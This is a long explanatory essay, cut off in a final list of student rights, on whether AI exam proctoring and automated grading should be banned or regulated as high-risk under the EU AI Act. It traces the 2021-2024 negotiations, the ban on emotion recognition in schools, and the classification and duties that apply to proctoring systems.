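# Should AI exam proctoring and student assessment be banned or regulated as high-risk?

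## What the software does, and what a ban or a high-risk label means

AI exam proctoring is software that monitors a student during a test and flags behaviour that may be cheating. It is also called e-proctoring, or remote proctoring when the student is somewhere else. Automated assessment is AI that grades work, evaluates learning outcomes or decides what level of education suits a person. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, classes both as "high-risk", which means they are permitted on certain conditions. During negotiations on the Act from 2021 to 2024, members of the European Parliament (MEPs), students' unions and digital-rights groups objected to discrimination and surveillance, and at least one MEP tabled a partial ban on exam monitoring.

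### A remote exam, step by step

A student taking a proctored final exam at home first installs a program or browser extension and gives it control of her microphone and camera. Products differ in how far this control goes, as Coghlan, Miller and Paterson explain in *Good Proctor or "Big Brother"?* (2020). They can capture images of the screen, read the content of web pages, block other browser tabs, analyse keystrokes and change privacy settings. Some also disable copy and paste. With the browser locked in this way, her computer does little except show the questions during the exam.

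Next, she holds an official ID card up to the webcam to prove her identity, and a human proctor, or in some systems an algorithm, compares the photo with her face. Some programs also measure her rhythm as she types her name and use it in place of a signature. Coghlan and his co-authors found one product that could ask for fingerprints. She may then have to turn her laptop in a full circle so that the camera shows the whole room, including any notes, phones or housemates.

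The webcam and microphone run throughout the exam. The software usually performs face detection, which checks whether a face is in the frame and which way it points. Face recognition, which matches a face to a known person, is less common. Developers train machine-learning models on thousands of video examples to spot eye and head movements associated with suspicious behaviour, such as repeated glances away from the screen. Other algorithms analyse voices, background noise and typing patterns, or detect a second person. All of these are indirect signs of cheating, since a student who looks at the ceiling to think produces much the same data as one who looks at a note on the wall.

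Some monitoring needs no camera, because the exam platform logs what each student clicks. *Detecting AI-Assisted Cheating in Online Exams through Behavior Analytics* (2025) covers 52 students and counts selecting text in the question area, right-clicking, and leaving the exam page as suspicious. These are roughly the steps a person takes to paste a question into a chatbot. About a third of the students did them often enough to stand out, and those students scored on average 30 to 40 points higher than the rest. That gap suggests the clicks are related to cheating. But the students were grouped by their clicks, not by confirmed cases of cheating, so the study can't show how many of that third were innocent.

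When the software detects something it classes as suspicious, it flags the recording or the student's name for a person to check. That person, usually the professor or a trained proctor, reviews the flag either during the exam, in time to step in, or afterwards from a dashboard. If the reviewer believes the student cheated, a misconduct case can go to an examiner or examination board. The recordings typically stay on the company's servers, or someone else's, for weeks or months.

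Some proctoring systems can end an exam automatically when they detect an anomaly, according to Giannopoulou, Ducato and colleagues in *From data subjects to data suspects*. None of the European legal cases they examined involved that feature. In those cases, a person reviewed the recording and a score for deviant behaviour before anyone made a decision. They add that it is unclear how much this review protects students in practice. That doubt seems fair, because the reviewer starts with a recording already marked as suspicious.

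### Live, recorded and automated proctoring

In live proctoring, a human proctor watches the student over webcam and microphone in real time. This may involve no AI, as when a lecturer keeps a video call open. In recorded proctoring, the system stores video, audio, screen and activity log, and someone checks them later. Automated proctoring adds algorithms. *Surveillance and Disability in Online Proctored Exams* (Kwapisz, Ackerman and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a system that identifies suspicious events for a human proctor to review, so a person is normally still involved. Fully automated proctoring in the strict sense, where software both detects the behaviour and acts on it, is the extreme case.

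Many commercial services sell a combination of features, and the university chooses the settings, so two institutions can use the same product and give their students very different exams. Most of what universities do with the software does not involve letting it fail students by itself, so an argument against that practice leaves most uses unaddressed. Even where "a human always decides", there is still the question of how that person reaches the decision.

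### Why its use grew

Online proctoring platforms first appeared in 2008. For a decade they served mainly distance-learning universities and massive open online courses (MOOCs), along with a few groups at ordinary universities, such as athletes who could not attend on the exam date. When COVID-19 closed campuses in 2020, universities had to hold exams off campus, and some saw remote monitoring as the only way to keep the results credible.

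How widely online proctoring spread depends on whether one counts institutions or educators. Coghlan and his co-authors cite a 2020 poll in which 54% of educational institutions used such tools. Giannopoulou and her co-authors surveyed staff at 38 institutions in Britain, Italy and the Netherlands between April and July 2021, received 194 responses, and found that 13.1% of educators had used e-proctoring during the pandemic. The two figures are compatible, since an institution counts as a user even if only one department buys a licence. The researchers warn against generalising from their survey, but it shows that many teachers ran online exams without remote invigilation.

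Most universities have since gone back to exams on site, but AI has created a demand for monitoring that doesn't depend on a pandemic. According to TNW's *MIT report says AI can complete almost any undergraduate assignment it sets* (2026), a committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology concluded that current models give credible answers to essays, problem sets, proofs and coding tasks. If universities can't trust work done at home, one obvious response is to watch students while they do it. They can do this without software, in an exam hall with pens and paper.

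### Software that grades and places students

The simplest form of automated assessment is marking an exam with fixed answers. Scoring essays is harder. Developers usually take essays that human markers have scored, train a model to predict those scores from the text, and use it to score new essays. *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (Bulut, Beiting-Parrish and colleagues, 2024) credits such systems with faster and more consistent feedback. It also warns that many of the models are black boxes, so a student may not be able to find out why they got a poor mark, and that a model can carry over biases in its training data. If the human markers were harsh on a certain style of writing, the model will tend to be harsh on it too.

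A computerised adaptive test gives a harder question after a correct answer and an easier one after a wrong answer, until the questions are close to the student's level. The Graduate Record Examinations, which many American graduate schools use for admission, are adaptive. A school can use a similar method to place someone in a beginner, intermediate or advanced class.

Some placement decisions have much greater consequences than the choice of a language course. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of a classifier that recommends a programme for pupils with special educational needs. Its inputs may include IQ tests, teachers' comments on behaviour, psychologists' reports and medical history. Staff may override the recommendation, but the Commission notes that a bad system could misclassify students and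 damage their long-term opportunities.

People debate proctoring and assessment together mainly because a misconduct finding, a failing grade or a wrong placement can each deprive someone of a degree or a career. The objections to them differ, though. A proctoring system captures a student's face, voice and bedroom, along with anyone who walks through the room. An essay scorer may need only the essay, so most of the privacy case against proctoring doesn't apply to grading. Grading mistakes are also easier to correct, because a second marker can ignore the machine's score and read the essay afresh. A student suspected because of her eye movements has to explain them, and rereading her answers often won't show whether she cheated. Someone could therefore consistently support banning exam monitoring but only regulating grading.

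### The Act's categories and terms

The AI Act sorts AI systems into four categories: unacceptable risk, high risk, transparency risk, and minimal to no risk (European Commission, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, 2026). The Act bans practices that pose an unacceptable risk. The Commission's *AI Act* web page lists nine, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and educational institutions. High-risk systems may enter the market if they meet set requirements, and the Commission gives exam scoring as an example. Transparency risk covers chatbots and deepfakes, among others, and the main duty is to tell people that they are dealing with AI. The Act leaves all other systems, which it treats as minimal risk, largely unregulated.

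Article 3 of the Act defines a provider as a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is a person or body that uses the system under its own authority, other than for private purposes. Usually the proctoring company is the provider and the university is the deployer, but a university that builds its own grading model is both. Biometric data are personal data that result from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, so data on typing rhythm can qualify as well as data on a face.

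Profiling is automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance, reliability or behaviour. *Early Prediction of AI-Assisted Cheating Risk in Online Exams Through Learning Analytics* (Akçapınar, 2026) used the traces that 52 programming students at a Turkish university left on their course platform in the first eight weeks of a semester to try to predict which of them would behave suspiciously in the final exam. The best model was right 73.1% of the time, so it misjudged about 14 of the 52. Calling every student low-risk would have been right for 29 of them, or 56%. "High-risk" in this data meant suspicious clicks in the exam log, so even a perfect model would not have predicted who cheated. Profiling also matters legally, because a system on the Act's high-risk list that profiles people can't use the exemption for minor or preparatory tasks.

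### What changes if a practice is forbidden

A prohibition applies to both the sale and the use of a system. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, safeguards added by a provider or deployer do not make a prohibited system lawful in employment. If the same system also matches a high-risk use, the prohibition prevails. This reasoning also applies to schools, because Article 5, which contains the prohibitions, is the same for schools and employers. The only exceptions are those in the article itself, such as the one that allows emotion recognition for medical or safety reasons.

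A high-risk label allows a system to be used under certain conditions. The provider must assess and reduce the risks, make sure that the system performs accurately, and design it so that people can oversee it. For example, a university could use software that tracks students' gaze if both the university and the provider met their duties under the high-risk rules. A ban would prevent this even with a tested product, a careful reviewer and students who agreed.

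The Commission's 2026 report describes prohibited practices as inherently violating fundamental rights, whereas high-risk status depends on the severity and probability of harm. Someone who wants exam proctoring banned therefore has to argue either that it is wrong even when the software works well, or that the safeguards will fail in practice. Evidence that today's products make mistakes is not enough by itself, because the high-risk requirements are meant to reduce mistakes.

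The labels also differ in when they apply and how they can be extended. The prohibition on emotion recognition in education has applied since 2 February 2025. The high-risk duties for education were due on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026, gives the new date as 2 December 2027. Until then, a university can run exam-monitoring software without the high-risk safeguards. The Commission can, within limits, add a use to the high-risk list by itself through a delegated act, but a new prohibition needs legislation.

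### Data protection law applies either way

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies alongside the AI Act. It covers any processing of personal data, so it applies to a lecturer supervising an exam by video call as well as to gaze-tracking software. A university needs a lawful basis for the recording, must tell students what it collects, and may collect no more than the purpose requires. Stricter conditions apply to biometric data used to identify someone. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects, which is one reason universities keep a person involved. Complying with the AI Act's high-risk rules does not automatically satisfy any of these GDPR requirements.

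The AI Act and the GDPR also assign responsibility differently. The AI Act places much of the burden for high-risk systems on the provider. In all the GDPR decisions that Giannopoulou and her co-authors collected, the university is the controller, the party that answers for the processing, and the software company is a processor that acts on its behalf. The Portuguese data protection authority added that a company becomes a controller itself when it uses students' data for its own purposes, such as improving its product.

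Their collection holds eight decisions, and in most of them the court or regulator accepted that a university may process personal data to hold an exam, as a task in the public interest. The decisions differ on how much monitoring that task justifies. The Italian authority examined an automated system with flagging in 2021 and found many violations, including excessive data collection. Two Amsterdam courts also considered an automated system with flagging, and both rejected the complaint. Denmark's authority reached different outcomes in two cases. Before the pandemic, it found violations in a high school's use of an automated system, and during the pandemic it cleared a university that only recorded its students.

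## How the EU negotiated the question, 2021 to 2024

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, about a year after universities moved their exams online, but its draft did not mention exam monitoring. The draft's list of high-risk uses had two entries for education. One covered AI that decides who gets into a school or university, or assigns people to particular institutions. The other covered AI that assesses students, including in admission tests. The list that became law in 2024 has four entries for education, and the Act also forbids using AI to infer emotions in schools, which the draft had allowed.

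| Use of AI in education | Commission's draft, April 2021 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding admission or assigning people to institutions | High-risk | High-risk |
| Assessing students | High-risk | High-risk, reworded as evaluating learning outcomes, including to steer learning |
| Assessing what level of education suits a person | Not listed | High-risk |
| Detecting prohibited behaviour during tests | Not listed | High-risk |
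| Inferring emotions from biometric data | Allowed if people are told | Prohibited, except for medical or safety reasons |

Under the draft, a company selling gaze-tracking software could have argued that the high-risk rules didn't apply because its product watched students but did not assess them. Negotiators changed the text so that the rules covered such software. One MEP, Marcel Kolaja, wanted to go further and ban the monitoring of minors.

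To become law, the draft needed the agreement of Parliament and of the Council, which represents the member states' governments. Each settled its own position before the trilogue, the closed negotiation in which they and the Commission agree a final text. Parliament's committees on the internal market and on civil liberties led its work, and other committees sent them opinions suggesting amendments. Kolaja, a member of the Czech Pirate Party who sat with the Greens, drafted the opinion of the Committee on Culture and Education (CULT) as its rapporteur.

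### Who checks the software

Kolaja objected to gaps in the draft's list of high-risk systems and to how the draft proposed to check those systems. For many of them, the provider would assess the risks, decide whether its system met the requirements and declare it approved, without needing a public authority to agree. In *The AI Act from the CULT perspective*, he gave e-proctoring as the main example from education and argued that a third party should do the assessment. He also wanted to encourage companies to release their code and training data under a free licence, because non-technical documentation would not let outsiders see how a system works.

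The argument for third-party checks failed. Article 43 of the final Act lets the provider of an education system certify it through internal control, without an outside body. This weakens the case for the high-risk label as a sufficient alternative to a ban, since the company that profits from the software also certifies it. Authorities can still inspect a product later and impose fines, but by then students may have sat exams with it.

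### The proposed ban on monitoring minors

Kolaja presented his draft opinion to the committee on 15 March 2022, and members had until 22 March to table amendments, according to the European Parliament's notice *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022). In *Russia demonstrates how AI can be abused*, Kolaja listed e-proctoring as one of his three priorities, along with remote biometric recognition and AI in the media. He proposed adding exam monitoring to the high-risk list for students in general and prohibiting it for minors.

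Parltrack, a website that republishes Parliament's records, has the text on its page *Activities of Marcel KOLAJA related to 2021/0106(COD)*. Amendment 185 would have added to Article 5 a ban on selling or using AI systems "targeting minors" to monitor or detect prohibited behaviour during tests at educational and training institutions. Amendment 104 was the matching recital, an introductory paragraph that explains the articles of an EU law. In it, Kolaja called e-proctoring intrusive and noted that schools have power over their pupils. He argued that monitoring within such a relationship poses an unacceptable risk to minors' fundamental rights, notably their private life, data protection and dignity.

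The case for a prohibition needs reasons like these, which apply even if the software makes no mistakes. A perfectly accurate system would still watch a child who is in no position to refuse.

But the amendment would have left most university proctoring alone, since most university students are adults. Its scope was also unclear. The recital referred to systems "used on minors", while the proposed article referred to systems "targeting" them, so a 17-year-old first-year student taking an exam on a general-purpose product might have had no protection. The argument from power could apply to adults too, because a university can withhold a degree from an adult who objects to the camera. Either the argument supports a wider ban than Kolaja asked for, or it depends partly on the pupils' age, and the recital does not explain which.

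Kolaja tabled both amendments in CULT. Members' amendments there followed the order of the draft's provisions, and his number 104, on recital 24, falls between two that Parltrack's *57 Amendments of Victor NEGRESCU related to 2021/0106(COD)* labels CULT and dates 1 April 2022. The lead committees had a separate, much longer series, which Table.Media's *AI Regulation* (2022) put at more than 3,300 amendments. Eight of those were Kolaja's, all on biometric identification, and he did not propose the proctoring ban again.

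### The committee's opinion of 15 June 2022

CULT adopted its opinion by 24 votes to none, with no abstentions. Members of all seven political groups voted for it, from The Left to the far-right Identity and Democracy group. The opinion classified exam monitoring as high-risk but did not ban it. According to the European Pirates' press release of that day, this was because most of the shadows, the members who negotiate for the other political groups, thought Article 5 was outside the opinion's scope. The committee therefore left the prohibitions to the lead committees.

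The unanimous vote therefore shows only that MEPs from left to right agreed that exam monitoring belonged on the high-risk list. It does not show that they preferred regulation to a ban, because they had left the question of a ban for others to decide. The European Parliament's minutes, *Πρακτικά* (2022), give only totals for the amendments. Members tabled 270 and withdrew 61, and the committee adopted 55 and rejected 154.

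The European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on Culture and Education* (2022) added two entries to the education list: AI that determines which programme or area of study a student should follow, and AI for "monitoring and detecting prohibited behaviour of students during tests". The final Act includes the quoted wording. The committee's stated reason was that such systems interfere with students' rights to privacy and data protection. It also wrote that checking exam papers for plagiarism should not count as high-risk, but the final Act does not include that sentence.

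In its opinion, the committee described the monitoring it wanted to regulate as monitoring of students' "behaviour and emotion". This means that in June 2022 CULT was prepared to let software read students' emotions during a test if the provider met the high-risk requirements, which looks odd today. Kolaja himself had tabled a ban on emotion recognition in the same committee, but that too was an amendment to Article 5.

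After the vote, Kolaja defended the high-risk label with an example about skin colour. He said that if a student's skin is darker than the skin in the training data, the software may report that she is holding a dark object and then automatically report her as a suspected cheat. The example was hypothetical, named no product or student, and left out the human reviewer. It shows that he expected the label to mean someone would test for such errors before a school used the software. He made a similar point about software that recommends courses, which might suggest computing only to boys.

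Kolaja attached a voluntary list of those who had given him input. It includes the digital-rights groups Access Now and European Digital Rights (EDRi), the European Disability Forum, the consumer organisation BEUC, the technology company Huawei and the Czech testing company Scio.cz, but no students' union.

### Who else wanted to stop proctoring

Some national students' unions wanted to end online proctoring, though they took their case to universities and courts. In January 2021 the Dutch union LSVb called for it to stop (Erasmus Magazine, *LSVb wants online exam proctoring to end*, 2021). The union warned about privacy, citing journalists in Groningen who had gained direct access to exams while students were taking them. Malfunctioning software also led Erasmus University to declare 102 exams invalid, though it later reversed the decision. The union's chair, Alex Tess Rutten, told Times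 Higher Education in *EU lawmakers call for online exam proctoring privacy probe* that universities had turned to online proctoring "too easily".

In Germany, the student federation fzs and the education union GEW issued a joint position paper in February 2021 that called the surveillance tools some universities used in online exams unlawful (fzs and GEW, 2021). They were just as critical of universities that insisted on exams in person during a wave of infections, so they were not simply asking for a return to in-person exams. Calling the tools unlawful assumes that existing law already forbids them and that someone needs to enforce it, which is different from asking for a new prohibition.

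The federation then tried to have that law enforced. In October 2022 the German civil-rights organisation GFF, working with fzs, sued the University of Erfurt. According to Digital Freedom Fund's *Intrusive impacts of remote proctoring by universities in Germany*, they sought a ruling that automated proctoring software processes personal data unlawfully. In 2020 a court had refused to temporarily halt video recording at the University of Hagen because it found the harm too small, and it did not examine the law in detail. The Erfurt case ended with damages for the student and a ruling against the university's biometric monitoring, as heise online's *OLG Ruling* reported.

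The digital-rights coalitions that lobbied on the AI Act had priorities other than exam proctoring. In May 2022 they published a set of proposed amendments, and EDRi's *The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* lists fifteen issue papers on subjects ranging from predictive policing and migration to environmental transparency. None of the papers is about exam proctoring. The one on emotion recognition mattered most for schools.

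The European Students' Union (ESU), an umbrella group of national student unions, did not ask for a ban on proctoring either. In *BM84* (2023), a resolution of 11 May 2023, it rejected a ban on AI as "unproductive and inefficient" and called for binding rules. It compared AI in education to medicines, which cannot go on sale without serious safety checks, and opposed letting generative AI assess students or take decisions. The resolution responded mainly to ChatGPT and to universities that had forbidden students to use it. It does not mention proctoring, so its rejection of a ban is not a defence of exam surveillance.

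ESU did take up the subject in its *Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), published on 30 January. It supported the Act's high-risk label for AI in education and made several demands of its own:

- Students should always have "the option not to partake in proctored exams".
- Universities should have the right to restrict intrusive uses of AI, such as proctoring, and automated assessment decisions that affect access to higher education.
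- A human should always make the last revision of an automated essay score.

Its reasons included the software's deep access to students' devices and the added stress. It also blamed false flags against women, people of colour and disabled students on training data drawn mostly from white, able-bodied men.

The right to refuse goes further than the high-risk rules, which let a university require a proctored exam if the system and its use comply. How much it would help depends on the alternative, since a student who can decline the software only by postponing her degree has little choice. In the Erfurt case, the higher regional court found that the university's students had generally had no real choice if they wanted to continue their studies. The AI Act contains no right to refuse. The negotiators had already reached their political agreement when ESU published its statement.

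### Emotion recognition: from a notice to a prohibition

Campaigners had much more success with emotion recognition. The Commission's draft generally required only that users of such a system tell people it was operating, with stricter rules for the police and border authorities. Marda and Jakubowska, writing for the human-rights group ARTICLE 19 and for EDRi, called for a ban. They objected that the draft treated most emotion recognition as "low" risk and so legitimised a flawed technology on the European market.

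In March 2022, Kolaja tabled amendments 103 and 184 in CULT, which would have prohibited emotion recognition everywhere, with exceptions for health and research. He argued that the technology relies on the assumption that an inner feeling has a fixed outward sign, when expressions vary between cultures and situations. The European Pirates' press release of 31 March 2022 gives his example of a nervous job applicant who is telling the truth but whom the software classifies as lying. A nervous student taking an exam faces the same risk.

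The lead committees' draft report, published in April 2022, contained no such ban. In *EU Parliament's Draft Of AI Act*, Access Now called this a "troubling omission", and a coalition statement published by AlgorithmWatch repeated the demand. The next month the coalition proposed legal text that Access Now had drafted with EDRi and the European Disability Forum. The text would have banned emotion recognition in general, with a limited exemption for technologies that assist people with disabilities, such as a program that helps someone interpret other people's expressions.

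In April 2023, shortly before the lead committees voted, ARTICLE 19 (2023) published another coalition statement, in which the signatories asked MEPs to ban systems that infer emotions or mental states from physical, physiological, behavioural or biometric data. This wording would have covered some software that does not analyse faces. The prohibition in the final Act covers only inferences from biometric data.

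The lead committees voted on 11 May 2023, the same day that ESU issued its resolution against banning AI. The European Parliament (2023) published the committees' report on 22 May, and the full Parliament adopted its position on 14 June (European Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2023). MEPs wanted to prohibit emotion recognition in law enforcement, border management, workplaces and education. This was less than the general ban the coalitions had asked for, but it gave students much more protection than a duty to inform them. Parliament also kept CULT's entry on exam monitoring in the high-risk list, which would have let institutions use software to detect cheating under the high-risk rules, but not to infer students' emotions.

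### The Council, industry and the final deal

The Council, which had settled its position on 6 December 2022, was more cautious than Parliament. It did not propose to prohibit emotion recognition in schools or add exam monitoring to the high-risk list. It did reword the entry on assessment to cover AI that evaluates learning outcomes, including when the results steer a student's further learning. In the final education list, the wording on assessment comes from the Council, and the entries on exam monitoring and on the level of education come from Parliament.

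Technology companies wanted a short list of high-risk uses. DigitalEurope, their main trade association in Brussels, argued that a broad definition of high risk would impose costs on harmless products as well as dangerous ones. It objected to the list as a whole more than to its education entries. The companies got part of what they wanted in the Article 6(3) filter, which exempts systems that perform minor or preparatory tasks. The filter may not help proctoring companies much, because it doesn't exempt profiling, and software that evaluates an individual student's behaviour probably counts as profiling.

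The negotiators reached a provisional agreement on the Act in December 2023. Gizmodo's *It Sure Looks Like Governments Want to Let AI Surveillance Run Wild* (2023) reported that the agreement would ban emotion recognition at work and in schools, but called the banned uses "high-risk", the Act's label for permitted uses. Confusing the two categories can make it sound as if the EU had banned exam proctoring.

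Parliament proposed banning emotion recognition in workplaces, education, law enforcement and border management, but only the bans in workplaces and education survived the trilogue. This is probably because governments valued police and border uses and had little at stake in software that reads pupils' faces. The digital-rights groups had wanted a ban that covered everyone, and some still do. EPIC (2024), an American privacy organisation, told the Dutch data protection authority that December that emotion recognition is risky and ineffective enough to ban in all contexts.

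## Where the law draws the line between forbidden and permitted monitoring

The AI Act allows a university to track a student's eyes during an exam to find out whether she is reading hidden notes, but forbids it to use the same camera to judge whether she is anxious. Most exam proctoring is permitted and counts as high-risk.

### What the two provisions cover

Article 5(1)(f) forbids using AI "to infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and educational institutions, as well as placing AI systems on the market or putting them into service for that purpose. The only exception is for systems intended for medical or safety reasons.

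Point 3 of Annex III lists four high-risk uses, all in educational and vocational training institutions at every level:

- **3(a):** determining access or admission, or assigning people to institutions.
- **3(b):** evaluating learning outcomes, "including when those outcomes are used to steer the learning process".
- **3(c):** assessing the level of education "that an individual will receive or will be able to access".
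- **3(d):** "monitoring and detecting prohibited behaviour of students during tests".

All four entries cover systems "intended to be used" in these ways, so classification depends on the purpose the provider gives its product.

The recitals give different reasons for the two provisions. In Recital 44, the lawmakers question the science behind emotion inference for the reason Kolaja had given, and add that even the same person does not always express an emotion the same way. They call such systems unreliable and intrusive, and warn that they could lead to discrimination where one side holds power over the other, as in work and education. Recital 56 bases the high-risk label on how these systems can shape a student's education, career and ability to earn a living. It attributes the danger to systems that are "improperly designed and used", which implies that good design and careful use can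 make them acceptable. A proctored exam involves the same imbalance of power that Recital 44 describes, so the main difference between the two cases is the lawmakers' doubt that software can read emotions at all.

Recital 18 defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data. Inferring physical states, such as pain or fatigue, doesn't count. Detecting an obvious expression, such as a smile, doesn't count either, unless the software uses it to infer an emotion. The prohibition doesn't mention biometric data or intentions, but the European Commission interprets it using this definition in the *Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025.

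Those guidelines also interpret the exceptions narrowly. Medical reasons cover uses such as therapy, but not general monitoring of stress. Safety means protecting life and health, not interests such as preventing theft or fraud. A university therefore can't defend emotion inference as a safety measure by arguing that it helps catch cheating. A system that qualifies for an exception may still be high-risk.

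### Eight systems and where they fall

The Commission published separate draft guidance on high-risk systems, including those in education, on 19 May 2026. It extended the consultation to 23 July and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*. The guidance appears to have still been a draft in early December. Neither set of guidelines is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, as Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* points out. National authorities will probably still follow the guidelines.

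On the Commission's reading, common systems fall as follows:

| System | Status |
|---|---|
| Gaze tracking to spot hidden notes | High-risk |
| Software that reads stress or attention from a face | Prohibited |
| Typing analysis to detect cheating during a test | High-risk |
| Typing analysis to infer anxiety | Prohibited |
| Proctoring tool that also infers emotions | Prohibited |
| Homework plagiarism checker | Not high-risk |
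| AI that proposes exam grades | High-risk |
| Practice tutor whose reports feed into final grades | High-risk |

The February 2025 guidelines include gaze tracking as an example. Tracking where a student looks to check whether she is using unauthorised material does not infer an emotion.

The law firm Freshfields summarises the guidelines as covering intentions as well as emotions, and EPIC described the prohibition in the same way to the Dutch data protection authority. A score for "intent to cheat" calculated from a student's eye movements therefore comes much closer to the prohibition than a report that she looked left fourteen times, because the score is presented as a measure of her state of mind rather than her behaviour. Providers have good reason to avoid such labels, and universities should ask what a "suspicion score" is supposed to measure.

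Attention is difficult for a similar reason. The February 2025 guidelines forbid schools from using emotion recognition to infer students' interest or attention, but they exclude fatigue from the definition. Software that reports that a student is bored is therefore prohibited, while software that uses the same eyelid measurements to report that she is tired may not be. Before the guidelines appeared, Bird & Bird's *What is an emotion recognition system under the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* argued that gaze tracking to measure workers' alertness around heavy machinery should not count as emotion recognition. That argument is reasonable for those workers, but it would be a weak excuse for a provider that relabelled classroom attention as "alertness", since a school would use the software to find out whether pupils are engaged.

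The legal treatment of keystroke analysis depends on what the software infers. Using the rhythm of someone's keystrokes to detect anxiety is prohibited, while looking for signs of copying in the same keystrokes is high-risk. Software that judges the mood of an essay from its text is outside the prohibition, even if its conclusions are doubtful, because the words a student types are not biometric data.

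A monitoring tool whose main function is lawful can still be prohibited because of a secondary one. Under the guidelines, a gaze tracker that also detects emotional arousal or anxiety falls within the prohibition. A university that disables the emotion feature is no longer using it, but the provider may still be breaking the law by selling universities a product that includes it. Removing the feature from the version sold to universities would be safer for the provider.

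### Which assessment tools count

In its draft, the European Commission distinguishes summative assessment, which counts towards a grade or qualification, from formative assessment, which helps a student improve. Only AI used for summative assessment falls under point 3(b). AI that proposes exam grades is therefore high-risk even if a teacher approves each grade, because human involvement does not change the system's purpose.

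A practice tutor that gives feedback and adjusts the difficulty of exercises is normally not high-risk. It becomes high-risk if it also writes end-of-unit reports that the teacher uses to decide final grades. Schools could miss this, because a homework aid can become a grading tool without any change to the software. The provider classifies the product by its intended purpose, so if it sells the tutor for practice only and a teacher grades from the reports anyway, the school may be using the tutor outside that purpose. Under Article 25 of the Act, a user that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties.

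Under the draft, point 3(d) covers only systems that both monitor students and detect prohibited behaviour during a controlled test, whether online or in an exam hall. The plagiarism checker falls outside point 3(d) because students write homework unsupervised and the software checks it only after they hand it in. A camera that only records, with no software to detect cheating, is also outside it, though the GDPR still applies.

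By the same logic, a detector that estimates whether a chatbot wrote an essay would probably not count as exam monitoring. A student it wrongly flags could face the same misconduct hearing as one flagged by a webcam, so the legal boundary depends more on the setting of the work than on the harm to the student.

### Two exemptions for proctoring software

Under Article 6(3), a provider can exempt a system from high-risk status if it meets at least one of these conditions:

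- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of a completed human activity.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper review.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

The provider makes this judgement itself and must document it. A system that profiles people can never qualify for the exemption. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* page gives two examples of proctoring that the Commission considers exempt, and both also appear in the draft.

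In identity verification, software compares a student's ID or face scan with the registered candidate, and a human proctor decides what to do about a mismatch. The Commission treats this as a narrow procedural task, which is defensible because checking whether two images show the same person does not evaluate the student's behaviour or performance. But many proctoring products combine the identity check with monitoring, and the draft treats linked components as a single system if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about someone. The check would then lose its exemption unless it is separable from the rest of the product.

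The other example is much harder to justify. A human proctor notices a student repeatedly looking away or typing as if copying, and asks an AI system to check the suspicion. The system, trained on known cases of cheating, analyses the student's data and reports that her behaviour is consistent with cheating, citing unusual keystrokes or mouse movements. The proctor may then start a formal investigation. The Commission exempts this use as an improvement to a completed human activity.

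Exam proctoring looks like profiling, since the system automatically processes a student's personal data to evaluate her behaviour. Its output is a judgement of how one identified student behaved, and she may face an investigation because of it. A provider could reply that its software assesses a few minutes of an exam and not the student as a person, but that distinction is weak given what the output is used for. Elsewhere in the draft, the Commission says that AI systems used in education will often profile people and must always count as high-risk when they do.

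The example also fits badly with the condition it relies on. A suspicion is not a completed assessment, and under the draft an improvement must not reverse the human result or change anyone's legal position. The system in the example can reverse a suspicion by "denying" it, or lead to a misconduct case by confirming it. The draft also says that requiring human involvement isn't enough for a provider to escape high-risk status, but little else separates this exempt tool from an ordinary high-risk one. A company could sell nearly the same detection software as a "confirmation tool" and ask a proctor to flag a suspicion with a click first.

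If the Commission keeps the example in its final guidelines, providers will have an official text to cite against the wording of Article 6(3). The wording should prevail, because guidance can't change the Act. Until a court or the Commission settles the point, a university would be wise to treat such a tool as high-risk. Otherwise, the student under suspicion could lose the protections that depend on that classification.

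### What providers and universities must do

The law firm Osborne Clarke has published the full Act with the July 2026 changes marked, as *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Before selling a high-risk proctoring or grading system, the provider must:

- identify and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and keep doing so throughout the system's life;
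- use training and test data that are relevant and sufficiently representative, and check them for bias;
- write technical documentation and instructions, including the system's accuracy and known limits;
- build in automatic logs and ways for a person to understand, override or stop the system;
- meet suitable standards of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity;
- assess the system's compliance, put a CE mark on it and register it in an EU database.

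After the sale, the provider must monitor how the system performs and report serious incidents to the authorities.

The university must follow the system's instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. It must tell students that it is using the system to make or help make decisions about them. It must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system poses a risk to students' rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

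Public universities, and private ones that provide public services, must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use. Article 27 requires them to describe who will be affected, what harm could follow, how people will oversee the system and what the university will do if something goes wrong. In November 2026 the Commission opened a consultation, running until 15 January 2027, on a template for this assessment (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Universities will have to use the final template and send their results to the national authority.

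### Who enforces the rules, and what a student can demand

Once a provider has certified its own product, national market surveillance authorities can demand documents, investigate, and order the provider to correct or withdraw it. Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can also request documentation. Data protection authorities remain responsible for enforcing the GDPR.

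A company that breaks a prohibition can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The maximum for breaching the high-risk duties is €15 million or 3%. Each member state decides how far its public bodies can be fined, so a state university may face no fine.

A student can use several rights:

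- **Information:** the university must tell her that it uses a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about her.
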